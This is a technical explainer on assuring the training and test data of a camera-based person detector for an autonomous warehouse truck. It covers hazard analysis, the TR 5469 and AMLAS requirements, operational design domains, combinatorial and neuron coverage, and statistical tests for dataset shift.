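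A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, makes the search more systematic. A group applies guidewords such as "No", "Less" and "Wrong" to each part of a design. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes applying the method to datasets and gives missing night-time pedestrians as an example. For the truck, the group might examine the entry "images of people kneeling in dim aisles". "No" could lead them to consider that there are no such images, "Less" to find that three volunteers posed for all of them, and "Wrong" to find that an annotator drew boxes around only the heads. The method is laborious and depends on the participants' judgment, so the group should include someone from the night shift.

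An annex to TR 5469 scales this effort to the risk. It mostly quotes the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). For low requirements, developers examine and record the main causes of lost safety and turn them into data attributes. For middle requirements, they also analyse what makes the particular environment difficult for machine learning and record why they chose each value. For high requirements, they also search past studies and use a technique such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. The annex does not match these grades to SILs, so a developer aiming for SIL 2 has to justify their choice of grade.

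### The four questions in TR 5469

Clause 9.3.3 of TR 5469 contains four questions for checking a dataset against the hazard analysis. The last column gives an example of a bad answer for the truck.

| Question | How a developer can answer it | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does every dangerous scenario have data? | Translate each hazard into a set of attribute values and look for images that have them | No image shows anyone kneeling in dim light |
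| Are the reasonable variations of each scenario present? | Check how the other attributes vary within those images | Every kneeling person wears a high-visibility vest |
| Is the data large and diverse enough? | Derive the amount from the risk reduction needed, and examine the collection process for bias | One volunteer appears in 400 images |
| Are the results stable under expected variation? | Keep test data independent of training data, then alter inputs in ways that should not change the answer | The detector loses a person when the image is slightly darker |

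A developer can answer most of these questions before training a model. The fourth needs a trained detector, and if the answer is bad, the developer may have to go back and collect more images.

The third question refers to "complete coverage of the possible states of the system after training", wording that is too ambitious because nobody could demonstrate such coverage for a network with millions of parameters. An assessor would do better to judge by the suggested answers, which are more modest.

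The questions also focus mainly on test data, since the first concerns all the datasets but the other three mention only the test set. This priority is defensible because a good test set will reveal a poor training set. If the test set contains no kneeling workers, even a good training set cannot make up for their absence.

The same report gives the example of a driverless warehouse platform that closely resembles the invented truck. Its cameras feed a neural network that estimates distances, and the platform makes a protective stop if something is too close. The report puts the network in Class II. It lists the right questions, including how the training images relate to the operating environment and how many are sufficient, but its published analysis covers only how to verify the network's output and gives no number of images. A developer who wants to rely on the Class II classification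 would first have to answer those questions.

### Four properties that can conflict

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) describes a six-stage method for building a safety case for a learned component. The data stage requires developers to specify four properties.

One example of a relevance requirement limits a vehicle's training images to camera positions like the vehicle's own, which rules out aerial photographs. Completeness means covering the kinds of variation named in the safety requirements.

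Accuracy depends largely on the labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite an eye-scan model whose errors fell by 30% when three specialists resolved their disagreements over labels by discussion instead of majority vote. Balance concerns the number of examples of each class or condition. In the data for a model that predicted acute kidney failure, 93.6% of the patients were men, so a good overall score could have hidden poor results for women.

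Balance and representativeness often conflict. Suppose one encounter in 200 at the customer's site involves a kneeling person. A representative training set with 20,000 images, each showing one person, would contain 100 kneeling people. Lighting, clothing, occlusion and distance alone give 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 combinations, so at least 44 would have no kneeling example. A set of the same size split equally among four postures would contain 5,000 kneeling people, an average of about 35 per combination. The balanced set is probably better for training.

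AIST warns that a model trained on many risk-prone cases sometimes performs worse on other cases. For example, the truck might start to brake for cartons, and workers tired of false stops may find a way to switch the detector off. Over-representing risk-prone cases in the test set also distorts the results. If a quarter of the people in a test set are kneeling, the developer must weight the results by how often people kneel at the site before estimating the site's miss rate.

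Completeness can conflict with accuracy and relevance too. The rarest combinations of conditions, such as a mostly hidden person lying in very dim light, are hard to photograph and label. Computer-generated images can fill the gap with exact labels, but they don't come from a real warehouse, so the developer has to show separately that they are relevant.

AMLAS deals with some of these conflicts by separating the data by purpose. The development team has its own sets for training and testing. Other people collect a verification set of realistic but difficult cases, looking for ones that make the model fail, and keep it hidden from the developers. If the developers saw this set, they might train the model to handle those particular images without fixing the general weakness.

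### Writing the requirements

Here are three data requirements for the truck. The last is a bad one.

1. The test set shall contain at least 300 images of people kneeling in dim or very dim light, 4 to 8 m from the truck's own model of camera at its production height. They shall show at least 30 people, none of whom appears in more than 20 of the images.
2. Two annotators shall independently draw a box around the visible part of every person in every image. If only one of them marks a person, or their boxes overlap by less than 80%, a third annotator shall decide.
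3. The data shall be representative of people in typical warehouse conditions.

Requirement 1 starts from a hazard and specifies the dataset, the attribute values and the camera. The figure of 300 has to follow from the miss rate that the hazard analysis allows for kneeling people and from the confidence the assessor wants in the test.

Annotators need the level of detail in Requirement 2. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) lists unclear class definitions, omitted attributes and badly drawn boxes among the known problems, and argues that general data requirements often overlook them. Without an instruction, one annotator might box only the visible back of a kneeling man while another guesses where his legs are. However, the requirement catches only disagreements between annotators. In a road-marking example in TR 5469, a third annotator also labels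 a random 10% of the images, which could reveal mistakes that the first two share.

No dataset could clearly fail requirement 3. It does not name a dataset or a warehouse, and "typical" invites the developer to leave out the rare conditions in which people get hurt. A corrected version would be:

3. In the site test set, the share of people in each lighting value shall differ by no more than five percentage points from the share in a two-week survey of encounters at the customer's warehouse.

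In the developer's original test set, 10% of the people were in dim aisles, compared with 60% of encounters at the customer's site. The test set fails because of this 50-point difference. The survey must not rely on the detector's log, which would omit everyone the detector missed. Human observers or fixed cameras could do the counting. The corrected requirement covers only how often each lighting condition naturally occurs, so the rare conditions still need their own requirements, like the first one.

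### Deriving an ODD from recorded data

An expert defining the operational design domain (ODD) can include conditions that nobody has recorded, such as a worker lying unconscious in an aisle. But experts find it hard to specify how conditions combine, and Christensen and colleagues consider some of the connections between them almost impossible to define in advance. They propose building the ODD from operating records instead.

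Each record becomes a point whose coordinates are its parameter values. A formula called a kernel then gives every condition a score, or affinity, based on its distance from that point. With one parameter, the affinity at distance *d* is exp(−*d*²/(2*w*²)), where *w* is the width of the kernel. The affinity is 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. With a kernel width of 20 lux, a record at 100 lux contributes an affinity of 0.61 at 120 lux and 0.14 at 140 lux.

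The contributions *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on combine as follows:

affinity = 1 − (1 − *a*₁) × (1 − *a*₂) × …

If a second record at 150 lux has the same width, it contributes 0.32 at 120 lux. Together, the two records give 1 − 0.39 × 0.68 = 0.73. Adding more records nearby raises the affinity, but never above 1. The method sets the widths from the spacing between records. Records in crowded regions get wide kernels that cover the gaps between them, and isolated records get narrow kernels, so a single outlying reading adds little to the ODD.

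The boundary is a minimum affinity, which the developer sets using records held back when constructing the ODD. The developer first chooses what share of genuine conditions the ODD may wrongly exclude. If that share is 10% and there are 999 held-back records, the minimum is the hundredth-lowest affinity among them. A new record from the same source then has at most a 10% chance of falling outside the ODD. This guarantee does not limit how many unsuitable conditions fall inside. If the developer has examples of such conditions, the method narrows the most influential kernels until every example scores below a set limit.

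Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two simplified versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one for vertical manoeuvres and one for horizontal. Because earlier research had defined the ODDs, they could compare the results with a known answer. They used 622,110 records for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one, and tested each ODD on a million points.

| Result at the 10% threshold | Vertical | Horizontal |
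|---|---|---|
| Test points that lay in the known ODD | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Points the method accepted that lay in the known ODD (precision) | over 99% | over 99% |
| Points in the known ODD that the method accepted (recall) | 59.2% | 46.1% |

The conditions the method accepted were almost always valid, but it missed about four in ten of the valid points for the vertical system and more than half for the horizontal one, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the known ODD. Half of the test points were small variations on recorded ones, which are easy to accept, so the method probably missed a larger share of the whole ODD than these figures suggest.

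The method would need some adaptation for the truck. It suits measurements such as lux and metres, but it converts categories to numbers and treats the gaps between them as distances. If the developer numbered the types of clothing from 1 to 4, the method would treat dark clothes as closer to light ones than to cold-store coats because of their order in the list. The threshold must also be chosen carefully. In an artificial test with five parameters, the method wrongly accepted 86% of outside points at a fixed threshold of 0.5. With thresholds set from held-back records, it rejected at least 93.6% of outside points across three test domains, including the five-parameter one.

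### Relevance by construction

If a developer derives the ODD from the training images, the images will fit it almost perfectly whatever they show. A dataset without kneeling workers produces an ODD without kneeling workers, so the assessment doesn't detect a gap that should have caused the dataset to fail. No choice of threshold can fix this problem with using the same data both to define the ODD and to check relevance against it. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their ODD reflects where data is dense and not which conditions are safe, so it includes unsafe conditions found in the records and excludes valid conditions missing from them. They recommend using the result as one piece of evidence in a wider safety case.

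The objection is much weaker if the records come from a separate source. Fixed cameras in the customer's aisles could supply the records for the ODD, and the developer could then compare the ODD with training images from elsewhere. Because those images might fail the comparison, passing it would be some evidence that they are relevant.

A developer who accepts a narrow ODD that excludes kneeling workers must also show that the truck will not meet any or that something else will protect them. A light sensor can enforce the ODD's limit on lighting, but the truck cannot enforce a limit on posture if its detector misses kneeling people. The developer must then rely on site rules and barriers, even though people in the warehouse kneel to reach the low shelves.

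The most useful approach is to draw up both kinds of ODD and investigate where they differ. A recorded condition outside the expert's ranges suggests that the ranges are wrong. If a condition lies within the ranges but has no records, either it does not occur at the site or the data is missing it, and somebody has to find out which. The aviation test suggests that there could be many conditions of this second kind.

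### Finding what the ODD leaves out

Comparing the two ODDs can reveal a missing value or combination of values, but not a missing attribute. If nobody recorded whether people were carrying anything, calculations with lighting and distance will not show that a large box hides a person's outline. To find missing attributes, TR 5469 suggests brainstorming with users and drawing on existing hazard lists such as the one in ISO 12100, cases from similar systems, and exceptional cases from early training trials.

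Annotators' questions can also reveal gaps in the ODD, such as when nobody can say whether to mark a driver in the cab of a forklift or a reflection of a person in a steel door. Missed detections can reveal gaps too. Suppose nine of the twelve people the detector missed in a test were carrying boxes. The engineer should then add a sixth attribute, which would double the number of combinations to 1,152 even if it had only two values, "carrying" and "not carrying". That increase gives developers a reason to resist new attributes, so an assessor should ask which ones they rejected and why.

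Trials of the complete truck may expose hazards that everyone overlooked, and TR 5469 gives this as a reason to test in the real world despite the cost and danger. The developer has usually paid for the dataset by then, so it is better to run a short trial with a person at the controls before the main data collection begins.

### Records that make the requirements checkable

An assessor cannot check any of the three requirements from the images alone. Each needs records that the developer makes during collection and labelling.

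| Record | What to keep for each image | What the assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Recording session or supplier, and a code number for each person; for simulated images, the simulator's settings | Requirement 1: the number of different people |
| Sensor | Camera model, lens, height, angle and exposure | Requirement 1: whether the images match the truck's camera |
| Site | Building, aisle, light-meter reading and measured distance | Requirements 1 and 3: the lighting value; requirement 1: the distance band |
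| Date | Date, time and shift | Requirement 3: whether the images and the survey cover similar periods |
| Labelling | Annotators' code numbers, version of the instructions, both original boxes and any third decision | Requirement 2: whether the annotators followed the procedure |

The code numbers for people matter because a camera that takes ten pictures a second could produce 300 images of one kneeling volunteer in half a minute. Christensen and colleagues merge each group of near-identical records into one, but keep the identifiers and count of the originals. The truck's developer could do the same with video frames, so that repeats do not inflate the dataset and an assessor can still trace them.

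AMLAS also requires a data generation log and a justification report. The log records the reasons for decisions about collecting, processing and adding data, including why any reused dataset suits the new setting. The report presents the argument that the requirements themselves are sufficient. An assessor needs both, because a dataset can meet every listed requirement even when the list omits a relevant case, such as kneeling workers. AIST adds that simple numerical checks cannot detect deliberately corrupted data, which is another reason to examine the sources.

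Many of these records are easy to make during collection and impossible to recover later. If a developer buys 50,000 warehouse images without light-meter readings, pixel brightness is a poor substitute because the camera's automatic exposure will have brightened the dim aisles. The images may still be useful for training, but they cannot count towards requirements 1 and 3.

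## Measuring how much of the operating environment a dataset covers

Once each image has a record of its lighting, posture and other attributes, a developer can calculate how much of the ODD the dataset covers. The result depends heavily on what the developer counts. With only 16 well-chosen images, the truck's developer could truthfully report 100% coverage by counting pairs of conditions, or 3% by counting full combinations.

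An existing dataset may allow only a partial count of the operating conditions it covers. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026), which looks for conditions missing from existing urban driving datasets, notes that some elements of an operational design domain (ODD) are easier to check in such datasets than others.

### Single values, pairs and triples

The simplest method is to count the images for each value of each attribute. The truck's ODD has 4 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 18 values, so a value with no images is easy to spot. But if every kneeling person in the dataset is in a bright aisle, "kneeling" and "very dim" can both have plenty of images while the dangerous combination of the two has none.

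For a continuous measurement, the developer must also check for gaps within the range. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) examined simulated flight data in which an aircraft's vertical speeds spanned 88% of the permitted range. When they divided the range into 100 bins, only 64% of the bins contained any data.

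Combinatorial coverage counts combinations of *t* values, where *t* is 2 for pairs and 3 for triples. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define it as follows:

*t*-way coverage = (valid *t*-way combinations that appear in the dataset) ÷ (all valid *t*-way combinations)

Three of the truck's attributes (lighting, clothing and posture) have four values, and two (occlusion and distance) have three. The totals are therefore:

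pairs = 3 × (4 × 4) + 6 × (4 × 3) + 1 × (3 × 3) = 48 + 72 + 9 = 129

triples = 1 × (4 × 4 × 4) + 6 × (4 × 4 × 3) + 3 × (4 × 3 × 3) = 64 + 288 + 108 = 460

An image of one person contains ten pairs and ten triples of values, so a small dataset can cover many combinations. In the table, a cell is one value or combination that needs examples. The image counts are theoretical minimums, calculated for one person per image.

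| What the developer counts | Cells | Fewest images for one example per cell | Fewest images for 300 examples per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 18 | 4 | 1,200 |
| Pairs | 129 | 16 | 4,800 |
| Triples | 460 | 64 | 19,200 |
| Full combinations | 576 | 576 | 172,800 |

The case for stopping at pairs or triples comes from conventional software. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) reports that interactions between two, three or four components account for most faults there. Kuhn's *Assured Autonomy*, a presentation from the US standards institute NIST, gives similar examples from automated driving. In one, a combination of two conditions caused a camera to miss a white truck against a bright sky. In another, sensors missed pedestrians because of three conditions: rain, the car's angle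 and the direction of the sun. Stefani and colleagues report that EASA's guidance anticipates pairwise coverage of an ODD.

For learned components, however, the idea that most failures result from only a few conditions interacting is still an assumption. *TestifAI* (2026) adds that combinatorial methods for deep learning have concentrated on covering interactions and have not modelled how those interactions affect the network's behaviour. A sensible compromise for the truck would be to require all pairs, plus triples for the attributes that the hazard analysis links to missed people.

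Covering every combination of values across all parameters is much harder. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026), by the same aviation team, sets this as the target for a simplified collision-avoidance system. The system's ODD had 192,000 combinations of altitude difference, vertical speed and time to closest approach. A dataset of 1.97 million records covered 6,455 of them, or 3.4%.

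The team then removed combinations in which the aircraft could not come dangerously close in the time left or were already moving apart vertically. Of the remaining 76,416 combinations, the data covered 2,001, or 2.6%. More than two-thirds of the combinations with data were therefore among those the team had removed as irrelevant. The low figures are unsurprising because the simulations had not been designed for coverage.

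Removing cells can also hide risks. A bad instruction could send two separating aircraft back towards each other, so a cautious tester might keep some of those cases.

The method also lists the empty cells, which is more useful than the percentage because the developer can use the list to plan data collection. For datasets with many attributes, Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish developed efficient ways to search for poorly covered combinations.

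### How 93% coverage can hide the worst gap

Suppose the truck's dataset contains 120 of the 129 pairs, which is 93% coverage. These are the nine missing pairs:

- very dim light with kneeling, lying or a cold-store coat
- glare with lying or a cold-store coat
- lying with a cold-store coat, with 51 to 80% of the body hidden, or at over 8 m
- kneeling with a cold-store coat

The first pair, very dim light with kneeling, may be the most dangerous in the table, because people kneel at low shelves wherever the lighting is poor. It occurs in 36 of the 576 full combinations. Uncommon conditions seldom occur together in front of a camera, so gaps like these tend to cluster, and the missing 7% is unlikely to be a random sample of the ODD.

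Calculating coverage separately for each pair of attributes makes such clusters easier to see. In an example from Kuhn, four tests of four on/off variables cover 19 of the 24 two-variable combinations of values (79%), but only half of the combinations for one pair of variables. In the truck's dataset, lighting and posture have the lowest coverage of any pair, with 13 of their 16 combinations present (81%).

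The developer can also weight cells by hazard. Suppose the hazard analysis marks 12 pairs as especially dangerous, and each gets a weight of 10 while the other 117 get a weight of 1. The total weight is 237. If four of the nine missing pairs are dangerous ones, weighted coverage is:

(237 − 4 × 10 − 5 × 1) ÷ 237 = 192 ÷ 237 = 81%

If none of the nine is dangerous, it is 228 ÷ 237 = 96%. The weights should reflect how severe an injury could be and whether another safeguard would prevent it. A developer who weights mainly by frequency will again give rare conditions little weight. Good coverage elsewhere can still offset a dangerous gap in a weighted average, so the developer also needs a rule that no dangerous cell may be empty.

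Full pair coverage would not be enough to satisfy the truck's first data requirement, which is for examples of people kneeling in dim or very dim light at 4 to 8 m. A dataset might show someone kneeling in dim light at 2 m, someone kneeling in bright light at 6 m and someone standing in dim light at 6 m. It would contain each pair of the required conditions but no example of all three together.

### Scenarios, distances and densities

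Scenario coverage counts sequences of events, such as a person stepping out from behind a rack as the truck turns, because a combination of attributes describes only a single moment. *SCOUT* (2025), which deals with automated driving, defines coverage to include behaviours and hazards as well as environmental conditions.

*What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures by de Gelder and colleagues: the share of the ODD that the recorded scenarios cover, and the share of the recorded driving that the listed scenario categories cover. The second measure can reveal that the list of categories is incomplete. For example, if 4% of the truck's recorded encounters fit no category, someone should review them.

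Distance and density measures treat each image or set of conditions as a point in space and examine where the points lie. The 2026 study of full combinations reviews several of these measures. A convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the points, including any gaps between them. If a dataset has very dim and bright images but nothing in between, the hull still includes every dim aisle in that gap. Another method draws a sphere around each point, but the result depends strongly on the radius and can exceed 100%. Kernel density estimation is better at finding regions with few points. It is related to the affinity score that Christensen and colleagues use to define an ODD.

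These methods work poorly on raw pixels. Moving the camera slightly changes millions of pixel values, while replacing a distant kneeling worker with a carton changes few. Developers therefore often measure distances between a network's internal features, the numbers it calculates between input and output. These features follow the content of an image more closely, but they depend on what the network has learned. If it never learned to distinguish a kneeling worker from a carton, the two may have almost the same features, and the worker will appear to lie in a well-covered region. Features from a separate network reduce this problem, but that network may have the same weakness.

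Coverage of internal features can also be easy to achieve. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) grouped a standard set of 10,000 test images into 40 clusters by their features. Just 40 images, one from each cluster, were enough to cover every cluster.

### Whether better coverage means fewer failures

Several experiments compare the combinations in two datasets. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced a measure of the share of combinations in one dataset that never appear in the other. Kuhn applies it to models that decide whether a satellite image contains an aeroplane. One dataset had 21,151 images of Southern California and the other 10,849 of Northern California. Each image had 12 measured features, and the researchers divided each feature's values into three bins.

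| Training images | Test images | Pairs in the test images that were missing from training | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California | Northern California | 12% | Drop |
| Northern California | Southern California | 2% | No drop |

The smaller dataset transferred better to the other region, which a comparison of size alone would not have predicted. But this result comes from a single pair of datasets, and other differences between the regions could explain it.

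Cody and colleagues ran a more detailed experiment with handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images and tested it on 10,000 rotated images at each of six angles. They gave each image four attributes: the digit, whether it belonged to the digits with closed loops, the density of the ink, and its region on a map. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images, produced the map. A rotated image counted as covered if all six of its pairs also occurred in the upright images. These are the results for four of the angles:

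| Rotation | Covered images | Accuracy | Uncovered images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9,839 | 96% | 161 | 81% |
| 30° | 9,625 | 76% | 375 | 51% |
| 45° | 8,317 | 49% | 1,683 | 18% |
| 60° | 7,874 | 31% | 2,126 | 10% |

Accuracy was much lower on uncovered images at every angle, so an empty cell was a useful warning. But a covered cell gave little reassurance, because about 2,300 of the network's 2,500 errors at 30° were on covered images.

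The researchers also trained one network on images rotated by 15° and another on images rotated by 0°, 15° and 30°, then tested both at 30°, 45° and 60°. The wider training set raised overall accuracy from about 73% to 85%, although the share of test pairs missing from training fell only from 7.8% to 7.0%. The comparison favours the second network, which had a third more training images and was trained on one of the test angles. In another trial, further training on uncovered images alone did not improve average accuracy, so filling gaps in coverage may not be enough.

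Cody and Freeman extended the work to six datasets on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer, using three types of classifier. In nearly every case, correctly and incorrectly classified examples differed in how many of the training data's combinations they contained. The difference varied greatly between datasets and tended to be larger for more accurate classifiers. Group size may explain part of this, because an accurate classifier makes few errors, and a small group of examples contains fewer combinations whatever caused the errors.

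In conventional software, one test with the right combination of input values can expose a fault, but one training example may not noticeably affect a model. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how often each combination appeared in the training data. In their pilot study of one dataset and several older machine-learning methods, an uneven distribution of combinations sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it. Adding data did not always remove the effect.

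None of these experiments monitored a safety function in service. They support using coverage to find weaknesses, but not converting a coverage percentage into a failure rate.

### Coverage inside the network

Software testers often measure how many lines of code their tests execute. This is of little use for a neural network because the same code runs for almost any image. *DeepXplore* (2017) instead proposed measuring neuron coverage, the share of neurons (the network's small calculating units) whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. A neuron that never exceeds the threshold might be involved in untested behaviour. In three digit-reading networks, 10,000 test images activated between 58% and 84% of the neurons, so the measure seemed demanding.

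Later work was less encouraging. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all the neurons, and reports that unusual failures remained even after coverage reached 100%. Different networks and thresholds may explain the contrast with *DeepXplore*, but a measure that depends so much on such choices is a poor basis for a pass mark. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its conclusion in its title. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) found that the variety of features in the test images indicated faults more reliably than neuron coverage did.

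Kim and colleagues also found problems with a newer measure, which tracks how neurons' outputs vary together. Changing only the order of the test images lowered the score by up to 10.4%. They caution that research in this area has mostly used adversarial examples, images altered to fool a network. There is much less evidence on ordinary failures, such as missing a kneeling worker.

Neuron coverage is also awkward for certification because it depends on the trained model as well as the test set. Retraining the truck's detector would change the score even if the test images stayed the same. The developer could not use it to specify the first dataset, since no model would exist yet.

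### Conditions that nobody listed

The main objection to combinatorial coverage is that, like a comparison of two ODDs, it cannot reveal an attribute that nobody listed. In the digit experiment, coverage was no longer linked to errors when the researchers left out the map region, because the other attributes hardly changed with rotation.

The same could happen with the truck. Suppose its dataset contains all 129 pairs but no images of anyone pushing a trolley. If the engineer adds an attribute with the values "trolley" and "no trolley", the number of pairs rises by 2 × 18 to 165. The dataset contains 147 of them, so coverage drops from 100% to 89% although the images have not changed.

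Missed detections can point to a missing attribute, as with the people carrying boxes. When there are too many misses to inspect one by one, the developer can group the images by their internal features and ask a person what each group has in common. This works only if the dataset already includes people with trolleys and the annotators marked them.

Automatic labelling can find conditions that the training data lacks. A general image-recognition model adds tags such as "trolley", "ladder" or "wet floor" to the training images and to recordings from the site, and the developer investigates any tag that is common at the site but absent from training. The labelling model may also have trouble with dim images, so people should check a sample of its tags, including images with few tags.

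The developer can also look for surprises in a random sample of encounters from fixed cameras at the site. If a condition occurs in one encounter in 200, a sample of 600 has a 95% chance of including it. A statistical rule known as the Good–Turing estimate gives an idea of what the sample has missed:

share of future encounters of an unseen kind ≈ (kinds of encounter seen exactly once) ÷ (encounters reviewed)

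If reviewers examine 2,000 encounters and 14 kinds appear only once, about 0.7% of future encounters will be of a kind they have not seen. At 20 encounters an hour, that is about one every seven hours. The estimate depends on how finely the reviewers divide encounters into kinds, and a sample taken in June cannot represent the winter.

### Choices an engineer must record

An assessor cannot interpret a coverage figure without knowing how the developer calculated it. The developer should choose the method, including the limits between categories, before counting the data, because moving the limit between "dim" and "very dim" by a few lux could put data in a category that had none.

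| Choice | Possible entry for the truck |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Separate results for the training and test sets |
| Attributes and limits | The five attributes in the ODD table, with a reason for each limit |
| Excluded combinations | None, after the shift leader's report about cold-store coats |
| Size of combination | All pairs, plus all triples of lighting, posture and distance |
| What counts as one example | One person in one image, with near-identical video frames counted once |
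| Hazard weights | 10 for the 12 most dangerous pairs, none of which may be empty, and 1 for the rest |
| Search for unlisted conditions | The methods used, and any attributes proposed but rejected |
| Minimum number per cell | A figure for each dataset, with the calculation or experiment behind it |

*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sets a minimum number of tests per cell and requires tests at the boundaries between values where feasible. For the truck, these would include tests with people at distances just under and just over 4 m.

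One example per cell is not enough. Stefani and colleagues accept a single record per bin in their check of flight data, but they suggest that future work should set the minimum with a power analysis, a calculation of how much data a test needs to detect an effect of a given size. For a test set, the developer can start with the miss rate that the test should be able to expose. If the detector misses a share *p* of people in a cell, the chance of at least one miss in *n* independent images is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To make that chance at least 95%, the developer needs the following numbers:

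| Miss rate in the cell | Images needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The 300 images in the truck's first requirement would therefore be about enough to expose a miss rate of 1% if they were independent, but the requirement allows them to show just 30 people. A detector that misses someone once will probably miss the same person again in a similar pose, so the developer must either photograph more people or make a weaker claim about the miss rate.

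This formula does not apply to training data. The developer can instead train the detector several times, with more images in the cell each time, and record the number of images at which the miss rate on separate test images stops falling.

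## Testing whether data from other sites, simulation or pre-trained models fits the site

Few developers take all their training images in the building where the machine will work. They reuse images from earlier customers, generate others on a computer, and often start from a model that another company trained. A coverage count can show whether this material includes the conditions in the ODD, but only for attributes that somebody listed. With sample images from the new site, the developer can compare them directly with the existing images and may find differences that nobody had thought of.

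Researchers call the existing data the source and the place of use the target, which here is the customer's warehouse. To sample the target, a person drives the truck through the aisles for 25 hours and encounters people about 500 times. The truck's own camera has to take the pictures, because images from ceiling cameras would differ from the source data at any site. Most of the tests don't need labels on the site images, but they assume independent observations, so ten frames of one worker count as one encounter.

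### Testing one attribute at a time

A two-sample test assumes that both samples come from the same population. It then gives the probability, called the p-value, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. By convention, a result is significant if the p-value is below 5%.

For measurements such as light level, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. At every value *z*, the developer works out what share of each sample lies at or below *z*. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

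*Z* = largest value of |*F*(source, *z*) − *F*(site, *z*)|

In the truck's source data, 10% of people stood in light below 200 lux, compared with 60% at the site, so *Z* is at least 0.5. With 1,000 source readings and 50 from the site, chance alone would produce a gap above 0.20 about 5% of the time, so even this small site sample would be enough to detect the difference.

For categorical attributes such as posture, the chi-squared test compares the count in each category with the count expected if both samples had the same proportions. Each extra test raises the chance of a false alarm, so the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% limit by the number of tests, which gives 1% for each of the truck's five attributes.

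The correction makes rare conditions harder to detect. Suppose none of the 1,000 people in the source data are kneeling, but three of the 500 people in the site sample are. If kneeling were equally common in both populations, all three would fall in the site sample about 3.7% of the time. This is above the 1% limit, so the difference is not significant. The developer should still treat any condition found at the site but missing from the source as a gap, whatever the p-value.

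Single-attribute tests also miss changes in how attributes combine. If the site has the usual shares of dim aisles and kneeling people, but people there kneel mainly in the dim aisles, both attributes will pass. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which separate KS tests did little better than chance when only the correlation between features changed.

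### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole images, or the features a network calculates from them. It needs a kernel, here a formula that scores the similarity of two images from almost 0 for very different ones to 1 for identical ones. In words:

MMD² = average similarity of two source images + average similarity of two site images − 2 × average similarity of a source image and a site image

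For *m* source images *x* and *n* site images *y*, with kernel *k*, the formula is:

MMD² = [1/(*m*(*m* − 1))] Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) + [1/(*n*(*n* − 1))] Σ *k*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) − [2/(*mn*)] Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

The first two sums leave out the comparison of an image with itself. If the three averages are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45, then MMD² is 0.60 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.20. For samples from the same population, the three averages are nearly equal, so MMD² is close to zero.

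To find out whether an MMD² of 0.20 is large, the developer pools the images, randomly splits them into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates MMD², perhaps 999 times. If 12 of the shuffles give 0.20 or more, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 1.3%. Each encounter has to stay whole in the shuffle, because splitting one worker's frames between the groups would make the groups look too similar.

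With a suitable kernel, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero only when the two populations are identical, so in principle it can detect any difference, including a change in which characteristics occur together. In practice, like other measures based on a network's features, it will barely reflect the presence of kneeling workers if the network's features for them are similar to those for cartons.

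Site samples are usually much smaller than source datasets, but the developer need not discard source images to match the sample sizes. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) compared a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs with a newer one of 2,031 and found that the test detected the difference more often when it used more of the larger collection.

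### A classifier that separates source from site

The developer can also train a second model to distinguish source images from site images, using half of each set for training and the rest for testing. If the two populations are the same, the model can do no better than chance. With 100 test images of each kind, it would have to classify at least 113 of the 200 correctly for the result to be significant.

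This method helps explain a difference as well as detect it, because the developer can look at the images that the classifier most confidently assigns to the site. Rabanser and colleagues applied it to a well-known collection of handwritten digits that was supposed to have been split randomly into training and test sets. Many of the most distinctive images were sixes, and the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right.

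A person can then label the most site-like images and run the truck's detector on them. If the detector misses many of the people, the difference is harmful. This takes far fewer labels than a full site test, but it cannot give the site's miss rate because the images are not a random sample. The classifier may also be relying on something trivial, such as a date stamp in the corner of every source image. It would then separate the two sets almost perfectly whether or not the people in them differ.

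### What a significant result proves

A significant result is evidence of a difference but not of harm. In one test by Rabanser and colleagues, the source data contained photographs of objects from one range of angles and the target data contained photographs from other angles. The methods clearly detected the shift, but the object classifier worked as well as before. The leaning sixes were also harmless. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, add that a large enough sample will almost always give a significant result, because no two real populations match exactly.

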